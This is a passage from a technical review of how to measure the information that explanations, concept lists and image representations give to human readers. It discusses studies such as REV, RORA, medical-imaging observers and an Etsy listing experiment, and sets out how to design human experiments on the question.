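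The researchers chose only photographs whose true concept values gave the highest score to the classifier's prediction. A participant who marked every concept correctly would therefore have reached 100% accuracy, so the concept groups fell short only because participants misidentified concepts. If the four scene types were equally common, an accuracy of 64.8% guarantees only about 0.5 of the 2 bits that perfect marking would have provided.

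People in this experiment replaced the concept encoder, and the interface calculated the label predictor's output. The results are therefore more relevant to interventions than to whether people can follow a prediction. Unlike the programs that simulate experts in most tests of interventions, a person correcting a list of 32 concepts might miss over 40% of those present, and the bird models of Koh and colleagues use a longer list of 112.

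The small advantage of concepts over example images is not reliable. The standard deviations of accuracy were between 22 and 30 percentage points. If these describe differences between participants, and the groups were similar in size, the 4.8-point gap between 8 concepts and example images is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. The fall in recognition from 71.7% to 56.8% is about twice its standard error.

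Ramaswamy and colleagues report an upper limit of 32 concepts, but this comes from a separate question about preferences. They showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the classifier, then asked which they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. The remaining 12% or so chose 4, so nearly three quarters preferred 16 or fewer. Participants could not choose a number between 32 and 64, and the accuracy of the marked scores was about the same for 8 concepts as for 32. The study therefore shows that most people dislike long lists and recognise fewer of the concepts on them, but it doesn't identify a number of concepts beyond which people can no longer understand an explanation.

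The participants also had little experience of machine learning, rating themselves 2.5 out of 5 on average. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model might accept more concepts in return for a closer match. An expert might also group concepts, as a birdwatcher does when recognising the colour of a crow's wings, back and tail at a glance. The number of concepts in a list is then a poor measure of the effort needed to read it.

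### Machine observers in medical imaging

Medical imaging has long faced a similar problem. Radiologists usually read the scans, but testing every new scanner on them is slow, so engineers use numerical observers, programs that perform a task such as detecting a lesion. An ideal observer makes the best possible decision from the image, while some others imitate human limitations.

Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, propose usable information as a measure of image quality for less-than-ideal observers. They took 11,130 brain images from scans of 1,113 healthy young adults and added artificial lesions. They then reduced the resolution and added noise to simulate a cheaper scanner with a weaker magnet. They also trained a network to restore the degraded images. The observers were neural networks of five different depths.

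Restoration raised a standard measure of similarity to the original images from 0.43 to 0.89 at the lower noise level, but whether it helped an observer find a lesion depended on the observer. In one condition, shallow networks did better with the restored images, while deeper networks did better with the degraded ones. Restoration had made some of the evidence easier to use but destroyed other evidence, so it helped only observers that could not have used the destroyed evidence.

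Someone choosing a scanner would want to know which of these networks a radiologist resembles. The main experiments cannot show this because they included no human observers. Lu and colleagues leave modelling human readers to future work and suggest using perceptual experiments, eye-tracking or experts' annotations. The results show that the choice of reader can reverse a comparison between two images, but they do not yet show which image is better for a person.

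They also argue that usable information is more sensitive than the usual measures. It kept rising as the observer got deeper, even after the AUC had levelled off. In one example with three classes, accuracy rose only from 0.96 to 0.97 between two stages of training, while usable information rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Log loss does change when confidence changes but the answers stay the same. But they describe calculating usable information on the training set and AUC on the test set, so overfitting by the deeper networks could explain part of the continued rise with depth.

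### Scores for written explanations

Researchers have compared usable information with human judgement more directly in work on rationales, short texts that explain why an answer is correct. Like a list of concepts, a rationale is a representation people can read. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses conditional usable information to score how much a rationale adds to a restatement of the answer.

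One of their examples is the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", with the answer "refrigerator". The restatement $b$ is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Two language models learn to predict the answer $y$. One, $g'$, receives only the restatement, and the other, $g$, receives the restatement and the rationale $r$. The score is

$$\text{REV} = -\log g'[b](y) + \log g[r,b](y).$$

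A positive score means the rationale supports the answer and adds something to the restatement. A score near zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it doesn't support the answer.

The restatement already contains the answer, so a reader with unlimited abilities would hardly ever need the rationale, and the corresponding mutual information would be close to zero for every rationale. The score can be positive only because the language model's predictions leave some uncertainty about which words in the restatement are the answer. A REV score therefore reflects almost entirely the evaluating model's limitations, which may or may not resemble a person's.

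Chen and colleagues tested REV on 230 commonsense questions. For each question, crowdworkers judged four rationales, one written by a person and three generated in different ways by a language model. They decided whether each rationale justified its answer, then rated how much new information it provided. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as the crowdworkers did, while two older scores based on accuracy reversed the last two. But a random ordering of four items would match the crowdworkers' ordering one time in 24, and the last two sources had similar REV scores (0.584 and 0.560).

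They also used 250 rationales that GPT-3, a language model, had written for correct answers. The sign of REV matched crowdworkers' judgements of whether the rationale supported the answer 80% of the time. These rationales were of high quality, so the crowdworkers may have approved of most of them, in which case a rule that always predicted approval would also have matched their judgements often.

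A later test was much less favourable. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A rationale that restates the answer to such a question reveals the answer completely. The researchers compared human-written facts with three alternatives that give the answer away, one of which also includes the facts. The second column of scores shows ordinary conditional usable information, which measures how much a rationale improves the predictions of a model that has already seen the question. The third column shows their own score, RORA.

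| Rationale | REV | Usable information given the question | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, written by people | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, followed by the answer | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer as one statement | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| Only "The answer is True" (or "False") | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

REV gave its highest score to the bare answer and its lowest to the facts. The ordinary measure also favoured the bare answer, which is correct for a measure of prediction, because nothing helps a reader predict an answer more than being told it. But people don't regard the bare answer as an explanation. A concept set whose only concept is the species name has the same problem.

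RORA tries to remove this shortcut in four steps:

1. Train a small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and identify the words it relies on. A small model is more likely to find words that give the answer away than to follow an argument.
2. Generate new versions of the rationale in which those words are rewritten to suit each possible answer.
3. Train a larger model on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on the rewritten words.
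4. Compare its log loss on the original rationales with that of a model that sees only the question.

Crowdworkers rated rationales that four language models wrote for 229 questions. Across individual rationales, REV scores had a correlation of 0.05 with these ratings, and RORA scores had a correlation of 0.36. The average rating was 2.69 for GPT-4, 2.32 for GPT-3.5, 1.16 for a small Llama 2 model and 0.39 for Flan-T5. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as the crowdworkers, but REV gave its highest score to Flan-T5, which the crowdworkers had rated lowest.

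This comparison somewhat favours RORA. Jiang and colleagues used a smaller evaluating model for REV than its inventors had, and they asked crowdworkers to rate what a rationale added beyond the question and answer, which is what they had designed RORA to measure. Even so, a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in people's ratings. The number of bits also depends heavily on the evaluating model. When Jiang and colleagues used a different language model for the last two steps, the score for human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381, although the ranking of the sources by human rating stayed the same. Such a score may be useful for ranking explanations, but its size is a poor guide to how many bits a person gains.

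Neither comparison measured how well people could predict anything. Crowdworkers rated how informative a rationale seemed, and people can be wrong about that. REV takes the model's own answer as the target, so a high score shows that the reasoning supports that answer, even if the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning that two language models wrote before answering. The average scores were similar, at 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and LaMDA 59%. A person who trusted the reasoning would do worse on the questions the model got wrong.

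### An estimate of human-usable information

Frey and Ethayarajh come closer to measuring usable information for people. They studied whether product listings on Etsy had changed in ways that influence AI shopping agents without making the listings worse for people. The information in a listing that a language model could use to predict whether an agent would select the product rose from 0.645 bits before ChatGPT's release to about 0.79 bits afterwards.

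In the human study, 689 people each saw 20 listings, half from before the release and half from after it. Participants said whether they would buy each product, using their own words for "buy" and "pass". They then estimated the probability that someone who had seen the listing and a few anonymous facts about the participant would guess their choice correctly. The log score was the logarithm of this probability. A second question checked whether participants understood probabilities, and 525 passed.

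The average log loss was 0.891 bits for the older listings and 0.906 for the newer ones. The difference of 0.015 bits was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ranged from 0.044 bits higher to 0.014 bits lower for the newer listings. Frey and Ethayarajh conclude that any harm to human readers is small compared with the gain for machines.

But a small change can matter if there was little information to begin with. The researchers did not measure how predictable the choices were without a listing, because they thought it unrealistic to ask participants to estimate this. They assumed that it had not changed. About 36% of choices were "buy", so a guesser who knew only that figure would have a log loss of 0.943 bits. Against that baseline, the older listings contained only about 0.05 bits of usable information about people's choices, and a decline of 0.015 bits would be nearly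 a third of that. The data are therefore compatible with either no decline or a large proportional one.

A more basic problem is that the participants already knew the choices they were asked about. Log loss encourages honest probabilities because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Here, each participant only estimated how guessable their own choice was, and no one tried to guess it, so someone who answered "100%" every time would get a perfect score. Frey and Ethayarajh defend the method by arguing that usable information depends on the best possible predictor, and that nobody knows a person's preferences better than that person. That is a reason to ask people about themselves, but it doesn't show that their estimates of other people's guesses are accurate.

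### A direct experiment with people

A more direct method is to have people predict the target with and without the representation and to score their probabilities against the truth. For a set of bird concepts, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Specify the reader. This includes who the participants are, how much time they have, and whether they may use a field guide.
2. Randomly assign participants to see either the concept values or no information about the bird. Tell both groups how common each species is.
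3. Ask each participant for a probability for every species, and reveal the correct answer only afterwards, if at all. Pay them according to their log score, so that honest probabilities give the highest expected payment.
4. Subtract the average log loss of the group with concepts from that of the group without them.

In the toy world of crow, raven, cardinal and blue jay, a participant who is given no concepts should give each species 25%, for a loss of 2 bits. Suppose a participant who learns that the bird has black wings gives the crow and the raven 45% each and the other two 5% each. If the bird is a crow or a raven, the loss is 1.15 bits. If participants do equally well with cardinals and blue jays, the usable information is 0.85 bits, compared with 1 bit for an ideal reader.

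A third group could see the photograph instead. Subtracting its loss from the concept group's loss would show how much worse people predict from the concepts than from the photograph. The difference might be large for birdwatchers, but it could be negative for people who have never heard of a raven, because the concepts point out details they would not have known to look for.

How the loss without concepts is measured affects how informative the concepts appear. Lu and colleagues use the true entropy $H(Y)$ as the loss without an image, so they don't need to fit a second model. In an experiment with people, this would count any misjudgement of the base rates against the concepts. Measuring the loss in a group that doesn't know the base rates would instead favour the concepts, because anything that corrects the group's poor forecasts will look informative. Telling the base rates to both the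 group with concepts and the group without them reduces both problems.

When there are many possible answers, such as 200 species, nobody will give careful probabilities for all of them. Participants could name their three most likely species and let the program divide the remaining probability among the others, but this would underestimate what they know about the others. Ramaswamy and colleagues limited their task to four scene types. This makes the task manageable but changes what is measured, because concepts that distinguish a crow from a cardinal may not distinguish it from a raven.

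### Miscalibration

People's stated probabilities often don't match how often they are right. Suppose a participant correctly answers 80% of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. If they always state 80% confidence, their log loss is 0.72 bits and the concepts have 0.28 bits of usable information. If they give the same answers with 99% confidence, their log loss is 1.34 bits, so the concepts appear to have −0.34 bits of usable information.

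One remedy is to use half of the answers to measure how often participants are right at each level of confidence, then replace the stated probabilities in the other half with these frequencies. The overconfident participant's 99% would become 80%, and the estimate would rise to 0.28 bits. Makonnen and colleagues rescale their classifiers for a similar reason.

Whether to recalibrate depends on the question. The corrected figure describes a person together with a program that adjusts their confidence. This is closer to the formal definition, which concerns the best use of what the person extracted. The uncorrected figure describes a person who will act on their own confidence, so it is more relevant for a radiologist deciding alone whether to operate. A hospital that combines the judgements of several radiologists could use the corrected figure.

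Log loss is also infinite when someone gives the correct answer a probability of zero, as people sometimes do, so the experimenter has to set a minimum probability. The worst possible loss is 6.6 bits with a minimum of 1% and 10 bits with a minimum of 0.1%. If participants make this mistake on 2% of questions, lowering the minimum from 1% to 0.1% raises the average loss by about 0.07 bits, which is more than all the information the older Etsy listings appear to contain about people's choices.

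### Learning and prior knowledge

If the same people answer first without the concepts and then with them, they may improve through practice alone. Randomly assigning people to separate groups avoids this, as does having half the participants start with each condition. But people also learn within a condition, especially if they see the correct answer after each question, so the reader being measured changes during the study.

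Suppose a participant learns to identify four species from a new list of concepts, with feedback after each of 40 birds. Their average loss is 1.8 bits for the first ten birds, 1.2 for the next ten and 0.7 for the last twenty. An uninformed guess has a loss of 2 bits, so the usable information is 0.9 bits averaged over all 40 birds, but 1.3 bits over the last twenty. The 0.9 figure is appropriate for a list that people will see once, while a list that a radiologist will use every day is better described by the 1.3 figure.

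The methods for probes can be used to report both. The participant's total loss of 44 bits is the length of an online code in Voita and Titov's sense, with a person in place of the probe. Surplus description length would measure how much effort people need to become good enough.

Prior knowledge is harder to control because it is part of the reason for using named concepts. An experimenter could estimate its contribution by giving some participants the same values under meaningless names, such as "property 7" instead of "black wings". A linear layer trained on either version would make the same predictions. If people do much better with the real names, the difference comes from what they already know, and no measure that takes only the values as input could have predicted it. If they do worse with the real names, the names are misleading.

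### Small samples

Experiments with people have far fewer observations than tests with classifiers, and a few confident mistakes can dominate an average log loss. In the Etsy study, 525 participants each judged about ten listings of each kind, which gave a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.03 bits. With the same variation between people, 30 participants would give an interval of about ±0.13 bits, and reducing it to ±0.05 bits would take about 180 participants. A design with separate groups would probably require more, because differences in ability between people add to the error.

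Asking each participant more questions helps only up to a point, because answers from the same person are related. Someone who is overconfident about crows, for example, is likely to be overconfident about ravens. The analysis therefore has to treat people, rather than answers, as the independent observations. An average can also hide large differences between participants. If concepts give half of them 1 bit and the other half nothing, the average is 0.5 bits, although no participant gained that amount.

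Such an experiment is too expensive to run for every concept set a developer wants to try. A developer could instead test people on a varied sample of concept sets and check whether a classifier's results rank the sets in the same order as people's results. If they do, the classifier could stand in for people when comparing similar sets for the same task. The developer would need to check again for a new task, because REV's ranking matched people's on commonsense questions with several possible answers but not on yes-or-no questions.
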